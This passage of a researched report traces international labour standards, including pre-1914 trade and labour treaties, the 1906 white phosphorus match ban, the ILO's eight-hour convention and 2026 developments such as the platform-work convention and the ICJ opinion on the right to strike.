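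But the 1877 Act had already imposed both rules on Swiss factories. The only relevant law Dawson dates to 1894 is a Zurich cantonal law that limited women to ten hours a day in workshops the federal Act didn't cover. The French tariff law wasn't about labour standards. Its first article, which Serra quotes, offered the lower rates to countries that gave French goods reciprocal advantages and their own lowest tariffs. Huberman and Meissner give inconsistent accounts of who started the conflict. Their paper says Switzerland did, while their summary on VoxEU, an economics website, says France retaliated after the Swiss refused to adopt French labour rules.

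The episode was probably an ordinary quarrel over tariffs. The mistaken date also affects the statistics, because it treats Switzerland as following other countries on two laws that it had adopted before most of Europe. Both laws are costly, so the mistake matters less for the finding that trade spread cheap laws.

### What France and Italy exchanged in 1904

In April 1904 France and Italy signed a labour treaty that became a model for others. Huberman and Meissner describe it as a trade bargain in which Italy raised its labour standards and France lowered some duties on Italian goods. In *The 100-year Welfare State* (2014), Huberman likewise calls it a social clause in a trade agreement.

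Arthur Fontaine, the French director of labour, who helped negotiate the treaty and signed it, gave a different account. About 200,000 Italians worked in France, but only about 2,000 French people worked in Italy. Italy wanted its citizens in France to benefit from French savings banks, accident compensation and any future pensions. Under a French law of 1898, an injured foreign worker who left the country received only three years' payments in a lump sum, and if the worker died, family living abroad received nothing. Equal treatment would help Italy far more than France, so France wanted something in return.

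Fontaine said that the negotiators had considered trade concessions and rejected them, because labour treaties were hard enough to conclude without the complications of a trade treaty, and because workers would distrust an agreement that seemed to protect business interests. France instead asked Italy to enforce its 1902 law on women's and children's work, which was due to ban night work for women in 1907. French spinning mills couldn't employ women at night, and Fontaine thought that competing Italian mills, which ran day and night with women workers, made the French mills' position harder.

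Fontaine was speaking to fellow reformers, who would have disliked a deal over tariffs, so he had some reason to play down commerce. But the US report of 1919 also describes an exchange of savings-bank facilities for labour rules. And Huberman and Meissner's own list of treaties dates the two countries' agreement on favourable tariffs to 1898, six years before the labour treaty. They note that after the labour treaty, French exports to Italy rose by 61% and Italian exports to France by about 20%. If Fontaine is right, the treaty itself included no tariff cuts that could explain this growth.

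The treaty was enforced in an unusual way, by the threat of withdrawal. Italy declared that it meant to set up an inspectorate as reliable as the French one. Either country could withdraw at any time if the other weakened its law, or failed to enforce it, on the minimum age, night work, daily hours or weekly rest. The two governments were to settle most of the insurance arrangements later, one by one, so Italy stood to lose more with each new arrangement, whereas the fine in the earlier example of the two firms stayed the same from year to year.

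Italy put its inspection law and its night-work ban into effect in 1906 and 1907, according to Huberman and Meissner. But in 1914 it had only 29 inspectors, or one for every 52,000 workers, compared with one for every 6,600 in France. France had grounds to complain, yet it had signed further labour treaties with Italy in 1906 and 1910. Cancelling the first treaty would have hurt France too. According to Fontaine, some in France believed that the unequal accident law encouraged employers to hire foreigners instead of French workers. A threat to cancel the treaty was therefore less convincing, and Italy may have known this.

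### Whether labour treaties increased trade

Some governments wanted to link tariffs to labour standards. Germany's interior minister told parliament in 1902 that Germany could lower its duties if neighbouring countries accepted the same costs of protecting workers. But few treaties put the idea into practice. The US report counts 30 labour treaties between pairs of countries from 1882 to 1914. Of these, 27 gave foreign workers access to savings banks or insurance, and 19 of the 27 covered accident insurance alone. Only three were meant to equalize labour standards, and all three were between France and Italy.

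Huberman and Meissner estimate that a labour treaty cut trade costs between two European countries by about 9% in the long run, enough to raise each country's exports to the other by roughly 35%. The estimated reduction in the first year is only 0.66%, but about 92% of each year's effect carries over into the next, so the total approaches 0.66% ÷ (1 − 0.9248), or about 9%.

At that rate it takes about nine years to reach half of the long-run effect. Most of the treaties date from 1904 or later and the data stop in 1913, so much of the 35% is a projection. It's also hard to see how paying a pension to an injured worker's family abroad could raise exports by a third. Countries signed many labour treaties in the same years as trade treaties, and generally improving relations could explain both kinds of treaty and some of the growth in trade.

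### Why wheat exporters felt little pressure

A threat to close a market only works if the seller can't easily go elsewhere. Wheat from one country is much like wheat from another and sells at a world price, so when Germany fought a tariff war against Canada from 1903 to 1910, merchants could sell to other buyers and Canadian wheat exports stayed on trend. During an earlier tariff war with France, Italian silk producers, who also sold a fairly standard product, readily found customers in Switzerland. Makers of specialized goods had fewer alternatives, and Italy's specialty wine producers had to dump their stock.

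Trade seems to have spread labour laws within Europe but not to the Americas and Australia. In Huberman and Meissner's data, closer trade made no detectable difference in the countries outside Europe, where higher voter turnout made new laws more likely. Part of the reason may be that in Canada and the United States, national governments negotiated over trade while provinces and states passed labour laws, so a foreign government could not negotiate a deal covering both with a single government. But the sample contains only four countries outside Europe, and they differed from European ones in many other ways.

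Huberman also argues that labour laws could push a country towards specialized goods. The laws limited the work of women and children, which made labour more expensive and gave firms a reason to buy better machines and make more complicated products. Foreign buyers would then bear part of the cost of the laws through higher prices. His example is Belgium, which was slow to pass labour laws and at first exported mainly cheap textiles, but by 1900 was selling tramways to 40 destinations. The timing fits his argument poorly, because by that year Belgium had only two of the five laws in Huberman and Meissner's table, factory inspection and a minimum age of 12.

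### Laws that wrote down existing practice

Many firms already met the new rules before they became law. That would help explain why the laws that cost firms little spread along trade routes, since a government could pass them to please a trading partner. Such a law can still be useful if it stops employers from returning to longer hours in a slump. France hoped that its treaty would similarly protect the Italian law of 1902 by making it harder for a later parliament to repeal.

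Governments were also most willing to agree on rules they already met. In 1913 experts from 13 countries met at Berne to prepare two more treaties, and most of them preferred standards that would not require serious changes to any country's law. Among the major industrial countries, the proposed ban on night work for young people would have affected only Italy. The proposed limit on the hours of women and young people would have shortened the working day in just four countries. The age limit was lower than the one six states already enforced.

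Working hours were the most disputed subject at the conference, according to *Studies and Reports*. The daily limit for women was ten hours in France, eleven in Switzerland and twelve in Italy. Belgium, Spain, Sweden and several other European countries had no effective limit for adult women. The long growth in European trade had not led these countries to adopt a common working day. Diplomats were due to turn the experts' proposals into treaties in September 1914, but the war began first and they never met.

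## The ban on white phosphorus matches

In 1906, seven governments agreed at Berne to ban matches made with white phosphorus, a poison that destroyed the jaws of people who worked with it. The ban became the clearest early success of an international labour standard, although Britain, Sweden and Belgium at first refused to sign.

### A disease of the jaw

White phosphorus let a match light on any rough surface. Workers dipped wooden splints in a heated phosphorus mixture, dried them and packed them. Devlin (2023), in *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'*, writes that they breathed in the vapour and got the poison on their skin from the damp matches. Doctors thought the poison usually entered the jaw through decayed teeth. The gums swelled, the teeth fell out and the jawbone slowly rotted. Often a surgeon could stop the decay only by removing the jaw. Doctors called the disease phosphorus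 necrosis. Fischer writes that symptoms began about five years after a worker started the job and that up to 40% of patients died.

The economist John Andrews studied the American factories for a report published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1910). Fifteen of the country's sixteen match factories employed 3,591 people, and 65% of them, including 95% of the women, worked where they were exposed to the fumes. Some manufacturers claimed that the disease hadn't been serious for twenty years, but Andrews quickly found records of more than 100 cases. In one modern factory, 15 people had lost one or both jaws since 1880. The danger didn't bring higher pay, since more than half the women earned under $6 a week. Many workers didn't understand the risk, and one forewoman blamed sulphur for the disease.

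Most governments first tried to make the work safer, with rules on ventilation, washing and dental checks. These rules reduced the disease without ending it, and some depended on employers to report cases. In 1898 an inquest into the death of a worker at Bryant and May, a large London match company, led to the discovery of 17 unreported cases, according to a newspaper story in The National Archives' *The Match Girls' Strike*. Finland banned white phosphorus from its match factories in 1872 and Denmark in 1874. Andrews wrote that no cases had occurred in either country since.

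### What a safer match cost

In France the state had a monopoly on matches and had to compensate the workers who fell ill, so it had a financial reason to replace white phosphorus and no domestic rival to undercut it. Its experts found a harmless substitute, phosphorus sesquisulphide, which also made a match that would strike anywhere. France banned white phosphorus in 1897, Switzerland in 1898 and the Netherlands in 1901.

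Andrews concluded that competition between private firms was too keen for any manufacturer to switch to the safer match alone. The president of one American company said that it cost less than 5% more to make. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss, 1994) reports that a box of 500 to 1,000 matches typically sold for about five cents, so the extra cost was at most a quarter of a cent a box. The company had sold the safer match for a while, but customers who knew nothing about the disease had no reason to pay more for it, and the company gave it up.

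That was probably too strong. Bryant and May had once used half the phosphorus imported into Britain, but a speaker in a debate recorded in Hansard said it had stopped using white phosphorus by 1900. It had a reputation to repair after a strike in 1888 and the scandal over unreported cases. A large firm could evidently survive the switch, though ten other British firms were still using white phosphorus in 1908.

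Safety rules also narrowed the cost gap by making white phosphorus more expensive to use. Depending on the country, employers might have to pay for dental inspections, separate dressing rooms and a factory built to government plans. By 1895 Belgian manufacturers were so tired of such rules that they said they wanted a ban as soon as other countries adopted one. This was a conditional commitment, a promise to keep a standard only if named rivals also keep it.

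### The treaty of 1906

Governments started with a conditional commitment too. At a conference in 1905, most of them accepted a draft ban that would take effect only if Japan and every country represented there agreed, according to Hansard (1905). This condition protected everyone from being undercut, but it also let any of those countries block the ban.

The condition was still unmet in September 1906, when Germany, France, Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed a treaty that did not include it. Belgium, Austria, Hungary, Spain, Britain, Portugal and Sweden did not sign. A Belgian Chamber of Representatives paper attributes Belgium's refusal to the lack of agreement from the other states and Japan.

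Countries that exported many matches had more to lose from a ban. According to American import figures in Andrews's report, the seven signatories supplied only about 12% of the matches the United States imported in 1907, while Sweden and Norway supplied nearly two-thirds. These figures are a rough guide, because they cover one market and include safety matches, which didn't use white phosphorus. But both Sweden and Norway banned the sale of white phosphorus matches at home while letting factories make them for export (Hansard, 1908), which protected households but left match workers exposed.

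The treaty banned the manufacture, importation and sale of white phosphorus matches. Without the ban on imports, a signatory might have closed its own factories and lost their customers to Sweden. Like any market-access condition, the import ban did not protect a signatory's sales abroad.

The treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909), provided for no international inspectors or penalties. Each government had to enforce the ban on its own territory and send the others its laws and reports. Members could not withdraw until five years after the ratifications were complete, and then had to give a year's notice. The treaty took effect in January 1912 for most of the original signatories.

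### How Britain changed its mind

Britain had said that it would sign only if every country exporting such matches did the same. In a debate recorded by Hansard (1907), Lord Lytton told the House of Lords that this promise was worth little, because everyone knew that the American constitution prevented the United States from joining. The government replied that its own safety rules of 1900 had worked well, with only five cases in the first five years. It added that Sweden, Belgium, Japan and several other countries had not signed either, though Belgium could have cited Britain in the same way.

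In March 1908 the Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, still thought that British manufacturers weren't ready to give up white phosphorus. By December all of them had told his department that they would accept a ban if Parliament also banned imports, according to Hansard (1908). Britain had imported about four million gross of strike-anywhere matches (nearly 600 million boxes) the year before, and most of these probably contained white phosphorus.

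Gladstone gave two reasons for the change when the bill came back to the Commons, in a debate recorded in Hansard as *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*. When the government began drafting stricter safety rules, it found that they would cost the trade a lot. The firms that held patents on the safer processes had also agreed to let their competitors use them for a nominal fee. Without that agreement, a ban would have favoured two or three manufacturers over the rest.

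Lord Ronaldshay, a Conservative member, doubted that Britain needed the law. All five recent cases had occurred in one factory, so he blamed negligence there. He also feared that manufacturers protected from imports would form a trust and raise prices. Gladstone answered that only constant watchfulness had kept the number of cases so low.

The *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908*, in the Irish Statute Book, banned the manufacture and import of these matches from January 1910 and gave shopkeepers another year to sell their stock. Inspectors could take samples from any match factory for analysis. The Board of Trade could force a patent holder to license a competitor, which partly addressed Ronaldshay's fear of a trust. Britain joined the treaty a week after the Act became law.

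Sweden and Japan still hadn't joined, so Britain stopped waiting for every exporter to agree and decided to keep out their white phosphorus matches. Parliament could have done this in 1906. The main obstacle was probably that British firms were divided over who would control the substitute.

### The American tax and the Diamond patent

The United States faced the same problem at home. Moss found that nearly all the interested parties supported a ban, but no state wanted to act first because each feared its match factories would move elsewhere. The federal government had no power to regulate manufacturing within a state, but it could levy taxes, so reformers proposed a tax high enough to end production of the matches. Russia had already shown that this could work. It had taxed white phosphorus matches since 1892 and doubled the tax in 1905, and a year later only one Russian match in fifty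 contained white phosphorus.

The Diamond Match Company, the largest American producer, owned the American patent on sesquisulphide matches. If Congress had acted against white phosphorus while Diamond kept the patent, its rivals would have needed Diamond's permission to go on making strike-anywhere matches. Diamond offered them licences in 1910. A representative of the smaller firms told a congressional committee that they had accepted the terms "through fear of impending legislation."

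Diamond then transferred the patent to trustees, who asked President Taft to call on the company to give it up. Taft did so, and the government cancelled the patent in January 1911. But in a letter that Moss cites, the reformer Henry Farnam wrote that Diamond began to cooperate only after the reformers had documented cases among its own workers, which it had previously denied.

In *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912), the U.S. Congress set a tax of two cents per hundred matches. This added ten cents to a box of 500 that typically cost about five cents. The Act also banned imports from January 1913 and exports from January 1914, and required any imported matches to have a certificate from the foreign government that they contained no white phosphorus. American factories stopped making white phosphorus matches in 1913, so the country achieved the treaty's goal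 without joining it.

A manufacturer who tried to defraud the government of the tax would forfeit the factory. The average American match factory in 1905 had about $232,000 of capital and sold about $246,000 of goods a year. Using white phosphorus would have saved it at most 5% of its sales, or about $12,000 a year. Even without the fines and prison terms in the Act, cheating would have been unprofitable on average if the chance of being caught was just over 5% a year. This is a rough estimate, since not all the capital was in buildings and machinery, but it's far below the 47% that Stansbury calculated for the American minimum wage.

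### Which countries stayed out longest

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* shows that Norway joined in 1914, Sweden in 1920, Japan in 1921, Belgium in 1922, China in 1923 and Hungary in 1925. A country may have stopped making the matches before it joined. Finland joined in 1921, almost fifty years after its own ban. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) credits much of the later growth in membership to the newly founded ILO, which in 1919 urged its members to join the convention.

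The exporters that stayed out of the treaty may have gained customers in Asia, since India didn't join until 1919 and China until 1923. But the trade tables in Andrews's report end before the treaty took effect, so they don't show whether this happened. By 1913 import bans had closed Britain, the United States and most of the original members to white phosphorus matches, which limited how much trade outsiders could gain. The treaty database lists no withdrawals, so any losses to outsiders evidently weren't large enough to make a member leave.

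### The treaty on women's night work

More governments signed the other Berne treaty of 1906, which banned night work for women in industry. The UK Treaty Series (1910) shows that they included Britain and Austria-Hungary, although both had refused the treaty on matches. The night-work treaty probably required less change in much of Europe. The association that prepared both treaties had estimated that a million women were liable to night work in countries without a ban. But according to *Studies and Reports*, probably no more than a few thousand actually worked at night in the western European countries concerned. The longer list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that this treaty achieved more.

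The ban on night work was also harder to enforce. Cloth woven at night looks the same as cloth woven during the day, so customs officers couldn't identify it and turn it away. An inspector had to visit the mill at night or trust its records. A country that obeyed the treaty therefore couldn't use customs checks to protect its mills from competitors in countries that allowed night work, such as the United States.

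The two bans also affected workers differently. Changing the paste on match heads didn't require anyone to give up a shift, while a ban on night work could make a woman lose her job or part of her wages. This helps explain why Swedish women opposed the night-work ban so strongly. Governments were still arguing in 1932 about which women the night-work treaties covered, according to case documents in the International Court of Justice's *Employment of Women during the Night*. The following year, the International Labour Office proposed an exemption for women in management.

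### Why the match ban held

The ban was easier to enforce than the safety rules it replaced because it applied to a single substance that a chemist could detect. Under the old rules, an inspector had to judge the ventilation and find out who was ill. In one American state, the chief factory inspector didn't know that two of the state's match factories existed. The tax law made every manufacturer of white phosphorus matches register and put a stamp on each packet, so officials could also look for violations in shops.

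A cheap substitute, sesquisulphide, made agreement much easier, though it may not have been essential. Finland and Denmark banned white phosphorus more than twenty years before France adopted sesquisulphide, and people could use safety matches instead. But no other country in Andrews's survey followed them until France did in 1897. The substitute was cheap for the whole industry only because patent holders gave up most of their advantage under pressure from the British and American governments.

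The small number of producers also helped. The number of American match factories had fallen from 75 in 1870 to 16 in 1909, and Britain had only ten firms left to persuade. In Europe, strict safety rules had helped force small manufacturers out of business. In Japan, by contrast, families did most of the work at home, which would have made a ban harder to enforce and may be one reason Japan joined late.

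An import ban was enough protection for countries that sold most of their matches at home. The United States exported less than 1% of its production in 1905, so its industry had little to lose abroad. An import ban helped Sweden less, because its factories depended more on foreign customers.

The ban's narrow definition made it easy to enforce but left some workers unprotected. The American law covered only matches, and the government later published *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926), a study of the same disease in another industry.

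## The International Labour Organization and the eight-hour day

The First World War interrupted the Berne negotiations in 1914, and the peace settlement that ended it created the ILO. The preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) warns that harsh working conditions cause unrest that endangers peace, a pressing fear two years after the Russian Revolution. It also makes the familiar argument that poor conditions in one nation make it harder for others to improve theirs.

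In July 1921 George Barnes, a former member of Britain's War Cabinet who helped design the organization, gave the House of Commons an example of such competition, according to Hansard. British mills had once made Indian jute into cloth and sold much of it back to India. By 1921 Calcutta had more jute mills than all of Britain, and their owners were the people who used to import the jute.

### How a convention works

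Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual International Labour Conference. They vote individually, so an employers' delegate can vote against his own government. A labour treaty, which the ILO calls a convention, needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass.

Governments have to apply an ILO convention only if they ratify it. After the ILO adopts one, each government must put it before its parliament, or whichever authority can act on it, normally within a year. If that authority refuses, the government only has to report on its law and practice when the ILO asks, and explain what is preventing ratification. Governments that ratify must also report on how they apply the convention. By 1929 a committee of experts was examining these reports, according to Hansard (1929).

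Unions and employers' associations receive copies of the reports and can formally object that a government isn't observing a convention. If the government gives no satisfactory answer, the ILO can publish the objection. Any conference delegate, or another state that has ratified the same convention, can file a complaint. The ILO may then appoint a commission of inquiry, and a government that rejects its findings can take the case to the International Court of Justice.

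In terms of the two-firm example, this system can raise p, the chance that someone exposes a breach, but the penalty, F, is mostly embarrassment. The 1919 constitution let a commission propose economic measures against a government that broke a convention, but members never used this power and dropped it in 1946.

### Eight hours a day and 48 a week

The Treaty of Versailles named the eight-hour day or the 48-hour week as a standard to aim at, and the ILO's first conference took up the subject in Washington in 1919. Workers' delegates wanted an eight-hour day, while employers wanted a 48-hour week, which would allow longer hours on some days in return for a short Saturday. Governments proposed a compromise that used both limits. Delegates adopted it as Convention No. 1 by 82 votes to 2, according to Hansard (1929).

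The ILO's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919* (1919) set different limits for different countries:

| Where | Weekly limit in industry |
| --- | --- |
| Most members | 48 hours, normally 8 a day, or 9 if other days were shorter |
| Processes that had to run day and night | 56 hours on average |
| Japan | 57 hours, or 60 in raw silk; 48 for under-15s and underground miners |
| India | 60 hours in mines, some railway work and factories already under the Factory Acts |
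| China, Persia and Siam | None for the time being |

The ILO's constitution requires the conference to make allowances for countries with a different climate or less developed industry. But these allowances meant that the rule itself permitted a cost difference, since a Japanese silk mill could lawfully work its staff twelve hours a week longer than a French one. India, which was then under British rule and also received an allowance, was among the first to ratify the convention, but Japan still hadn't done so in 1938.

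Employers had to post working hours on the wall and keep records of overtime, and employing anyone outside the posted hours became an offence. British inspectors had found similar rules useful after 1844. However, each government could define its own exceptions, such as for unusual pressure of work, provided it consulted employers and unions and set a maximum for the extra hours.

The convention came into force as soon as two members had ratified it, in June 1921. This prevented any one country from blocking it, as Japan could have blocked the draft treaty on matches in 1905. But the first countries to ratify could also be bound while their competitors weren't. They couldn't withdraw until ten years after the convention came into force, and then had to give a year's notice. The convention also didn't ban imports from countries with longer working hours.

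### Why Britain did not ratify

Britain looked likely to ratify. During the conference, the government had cabled its delegates that the principle of the 48-hour week "should be adopted without qualification". In July 1921, however, the Minister of Labour told the Commons that Britain would ratify four of the six Washington conventions, but not the one on hours.

The minister gave two main reasons, both concerning agreements he didn't want to override by law. Railway workers had an agreement that guaranteed them 48 hours a week excluding Sundays, and some also worked every second or third Sunday at a higher rate. Unions and employers in many other industries had agreed on a normal week of 48 hours with overtime on top, whereas the convention treated overtime as exceptional.

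Neither reason was about foreign competition. Barnes brought up competition when he argued for ratification. He said that India had already done more by coming down to 60 hours than anyone was asking of Britain, and that Britain had no right to ask this of India without following its example.

Britain accepted four conventions that required almost no change. It refused the two on hours and maternity, which, as Barnes pointed out, were the only ones that would have affected it. Before the war, European governments had similarly been more willing to copy a trading partner's cheap laws than its costly ones.

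One member suggested ratifying the hours convention with reservations. The minister replied that other countries would add exceptions of their own until the convention lost much of its value. The ILO's head can guard against this by refusing to register a ratification that amounts to a reservation, according to ITCILO's training guide *Final provisions of Conventions*.

In 1926 labour ministers from Britain and several of its main competitors met in London and agreed on how to interpret the convention. The Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, had promised to ratify it if everyone meant the same thing by it. The next year the British employers' confederation publicly opposed the convention. In 1929 the government took a list of 13 or 14 further difficulties to Geneva, including, by one newspaper's account, the meaning of the word "week".

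This history comes largely from Tom Shaw, a Labour opponent of the government who had chaired the commission on hours at Washington. But Captain Cazalet, who sat on the government's side, also complained that there had been ten years to solve these problems. He said that 95% of British industries already met the convention's terms. Percy Harris, a Liberal, thought that employers wanted to keep working hours as something to bargain with over wages. There were also important exceptions to the 48-hour week. The government had lengthened miners' hours, and Harris said it had justified this by pointing to the terrible conditions of miners in Poland. Britain never ratified the convention.

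### Ratifications that waited for rivals

Other governments cited their competitors' failure to ratify as a reason to wait. Hansard (1924) records that the Dutch parliament had approved ratification, but that the government would complete it only when certain competitors were sure to ratify too. Belgium was waiting for the great powers that competed with it in world markets. Finland noted that Sweden hadn't ratified.

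Four countries did ratify, but on condition that others did the same. Hansard (1938) gives the terms:

| Country | Who had to ratify first |
| --- | --- |
| Austria | Europe's main industrial states in the ILO, and the neighbours with which Austria had economic relations |
| France | Germany and Britain |
| Italy | Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland |
| Latvia | Any three of the states of chief industrial importance |

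By June 1928 eight countries had ratified unconditionally and these four conditionally, according to Hansard (1928). Eighteen countries, including Belgium, Canada and Spain, had ratified unconditionally by March 1938, but the same four were still waiting for their conditions to be met.

In theory, conditional commitments should solve the problem in the two-firm example. If each firm signs a promise that binds it only when the other signs, neither risks being undercut. The conditions of 1938 could also have been met. If Britain and Germany had ratified, France would have been bound at once. Italy would then have been waiting only for Switzerland, since Belgium had stopped waiting and ratified in 1926.

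But neither Britain nor Germany ratified. Conditional ratifications by other countries could persuade Britain only if it valued shorter hours abroad more than its own freedom to vary hours at home. Cazalet did value shorter hours abroad, because some German industries that competed with British ones openly worked nine hours a day. The organized employers seem to have valued flexibility more. In that case they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, since they preferred no convention to one that everybody obeyed. Ratifying on condition that a reluctant rival does the same is also an easy way for a government to please its trade unions, because it may never have to apply the convention.

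Suspicion made agreement harder. People in Britain often objected that Britain would obey the convention and other countries wouldn't. Cazalet answered that newspapers, foreign trade unions and the ILO would expose any country that cheated. But governments could define their own exceptions, so it would often have been hard to say whether a country was cheating. As with night work, nobody could detect a breach by inspecting the goods.

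Once Germany left the ILO in the 1930s, there was little chance of meeting the French condition. By then the conference had moved on to a shorter week, and in 1935, with unemployment high, it adopted a convention on the 40-hour week. Only New Zealand ratified it before the Second World War, and it didn't come into force until 1957, after the Soviet Union had ratified. By 2023 it had 15 ratifications. Norway, Sweden and Finland ratified between 1979 and 1989, when the 40-hour week was already normal there. No country ratified two related conventions, on public works and textiles, and the ILO withdrew them in 2000.

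### Why working hours fell anyway

Many countries shortened the working day without waiting for the treaty. Belgium, Finland and Switzerland had eight-hour laws of some kind by 1924 but had declined to ratify the convention. Swiss voters had approved theirs in a 1920 referendum. In Britain, unions and employers had agreed on a 48-hour week. Trade unions were strong after the war, and governments feared unrest. Because several competitors shortened hours at about the same time, each probably lost less business to the others than it would have by acting alone.

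So the dispute over ratification was often about whether a country should give up the freedom to lengthen the working day again if its rivals did, and governments had less reason to ratify quickly.

Hours continued to fall as countries grew richer. *Working Time and International Competitiveness* (Hagen, 2005) describes a normal week of 40 hours or less in industrialized countries. ILO figures reported in the World Economic Forum's *Why flexible working is good for workers and companies* (2023) give an average of 37.9 hours in North America and 38.4 in Europe and Central Asia. But more than a third of the world's workers regularly work over 48 hours a week, the limit delegates adopted in 1919.

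Competition could still hurt a country that kept a shorter week. Jamaica attracted many foreign clothing manufacturers in the 1990s, then lost much of the industry to nearby countries where the working week was 48 hours or more. Hagen says some of these countries lengthened their working week to attract investors, while Jamaica apparently refused to waive its 40-hour limit. Keeping the limit did not protect the workers whose jobs had gone. Hagen gives no figures for how many jobs moved because of hours, and manufacturers may have had other reasons to leave, such as lower wages elsewhere. She also blames foreign competition for longer hours in some German collective agreements and for changes to France's 35-hour week in the early 2000s.

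### Whether ratification changes practice

Researchers have struggled to find a benefit from ratification. *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* examined seven fundamental conventions from 1981 to 2011 and found that ratification was associated with less respect for workers' rights. Samwer (2018), in *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards*, used data on law and practice in 132 countries over the same years. She studied the ILO's shift in 1998 towards promoting a few core principles and found no overall improvement.

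A negative association doesn't prove that ratification harms workers. Governments with a bad record may ratify to look better, and a few may then feel free to do less. Ratification may also depend on things that have little to do with working conditions. *The Adoption of Labour Standards Conventions* found that differences between legal systems help explain which countries ratify, while income per person doesn't.

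Another difficulty in comparing countries that ratify a convention with countries that don't is that both may follow it. Son (2023), in *Do international treaties have an impact only on ratifying States?*, traced maternity leave in 160 countries from 1883 to 2018. Countries that hadn't ratified the ILO's maternity conventions also moved towards the standards in those conventions, which Son attributes to a wish for legitimacy. If Son is right, a comparison between the two groups will miss part of the ILO's influence. But rising incomes and the growing number of women in paid work could have pushed both groups in the same direction.

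In 2020 the ILO's 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labour, which include slavery, prostitution and hazardous work, became the first that every member state had ratified. Countries that ratified it can therefore no longer be compared with countries that didn't. The ILO and the United Nations children's agency, UNICEF, estimate that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, about 54 million of them in hazardous work. The total was 246 million in 2000, but it didn't fall steadily. Between 2016 and 2020, as the last countries ratified, the estimate rose from 152 million to 160 million. Ratification doesn't give a poor family another income or pay for an inspector, so it's not surprising that child labour doesn't always fall as more countries ratify.

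### The rare use of Article 33

The ILO's strongest power is in Article 33 of its constitution. If a government ignores the recommendations of a commission of inquiry, the conference can approve whatever action the governing body thinks "wise and expedient" to make the government comply.

The conference first used the article in 2000, against Myanmar, after a commission found that the authorities there widely used forced labour. The conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with the country to avoid supporting forced labour. It lifted the measures in 2012 and 2013, after the military rulers began political reforms. It used the article against Myanmar again in 2025, following a coup in 2021 and another inquiry.

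In 2023, Belarus became the second country to face such measures, over its repression of independent trade unions. Its government had ignored the recommendations of the commission of inquiry since 2004, almost two decades earlier. Even then, each member could decide for itself how to respond.

These cases involved abuses by the state rather than factories that undercut foreign rivals. Governments have been reluctant to use the complaints system against ordinary competitors. A government that accuses a trading partner of long hours or poor inspection risks a quarrel and may receive a complaint in return.

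### Standards that others enforce

The ILO is a weak enforcer. It can't fine a government or close a market, and it depends on governments to report their own failures. On a more favourable view, it supplies standards for others to enforce, and the record on working hours partly supports this.

In 1984 the United States made "acceptable" conditions of work a requirement for its reduced tariffs on goods from developing countries. Congress didn't define acceptable hours, but according to Hagen, the State Department came to interpret them as a 48-hour week with a day of rest and paid, voluntary overtime. The United States has never ratified Convention No. 1, yet it made the convention's limit a condition for lower tariffs. Company codes of conduct adopted the same limit, as did bodies that monitor factories for Western brands, such as the Fair Labor Association and the Ethical Trading Initiative.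 The ILO has since joined in such enforcement by inspecting clothing factories in Cambodia and through a maritime convention that port inspectors apply to ships.

An agreed limit saves governments and companies from negotiating their own, and a producer can't so easily dismiss it as one rival's protectionism. But its enforcement depends on the enforcer's interests. The European Union's trade rules left out working hours. Even where buyers adopted the limit, monitors kept finding excessive overtime, especially in China. They partly blamed the buyers, who set short deadlines and made suppliers compete for orders. A worker who produces for the local market may have no foreign buyer to appeal to.

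### Platform work, strikes and money in 2026

The ILO is still writing conventions. On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. The convention covers pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management (the use of software to manage workers). *ILO's Historic Convention 193 Sets Binding Rules for Platform Workers*, a news report from June 2026, says platforms must be open about how their algorithms work and keep them under human oversight.

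A platform can undercut firms with employees by classifying its drivers or couriers as self-employed, which may free it from rules on pay and insurance. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) explains that the convention tries to close this gap by covering platform workers whatever their legal status.

The International Labour Conference adopted the convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Co-op News, *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*). The vote for Convention No. 1 in 1919 was about as one-sided, so the margin is a poor guide to how many countries will ratify. Governments now have to decide whether to do so (Ius Laboris, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work*, 2026). In the past, on average, about a quarter of member states had ratified a given convention 25 years after its adoption.

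A few weeks earlier, on 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice had held by ten votes to four that a much older convention, No. 87 of 1948, protects the right to strike. The convention protects workers' freedom to organize but doesn't mention strikes. Employers and workers in the ILO had disagreed for years over whether it covered strikes, and in November 2023 the governing body asked the court to decide, according to Fietta's *ICJ renders its Advisory Opinion on the Right to Strike* (2026).

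The opinion could affect many countries, since 157 of the ILO's 187 members have ratified the convention, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* (2026). It also matters for enforcement, because workers who can strike don't have to rely entirely on inspectors. But the opinion is advisory, and UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) notes that the court didn't define the right's exact scope. Governments can therefore accept the principle and still disagree about which strikes it covers.

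The ILO is short of money. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the ILO's budget, but on 29 May 2026 it owed 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million) for 2024 through 2026, Le Poidevin and Farge (2026) reported for Reuters. The ILO warned that it would be 27 million francs short by September if members didn't pay. It froze hiring and told the United States that an American wouldn't get the post of deputy head, which usually goes to the largest contributor, unless the country paid.

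Other members are also behind on their dues, including China and Germany, according to IndustriALL, a global union federation. Managers had already proposed moving posts out of Geneva, including 50 to Turin, which would save $6 million over two years, according to Reuters' *ILO could face job losses if US does not pay dues* (2025). Under the ILO's constitution, a member that falls two full years behind on its contributions loses its vote unless the conference excuses it, but there is no such automatic penalty for breaking a convention.

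## Child labour and competition between American states

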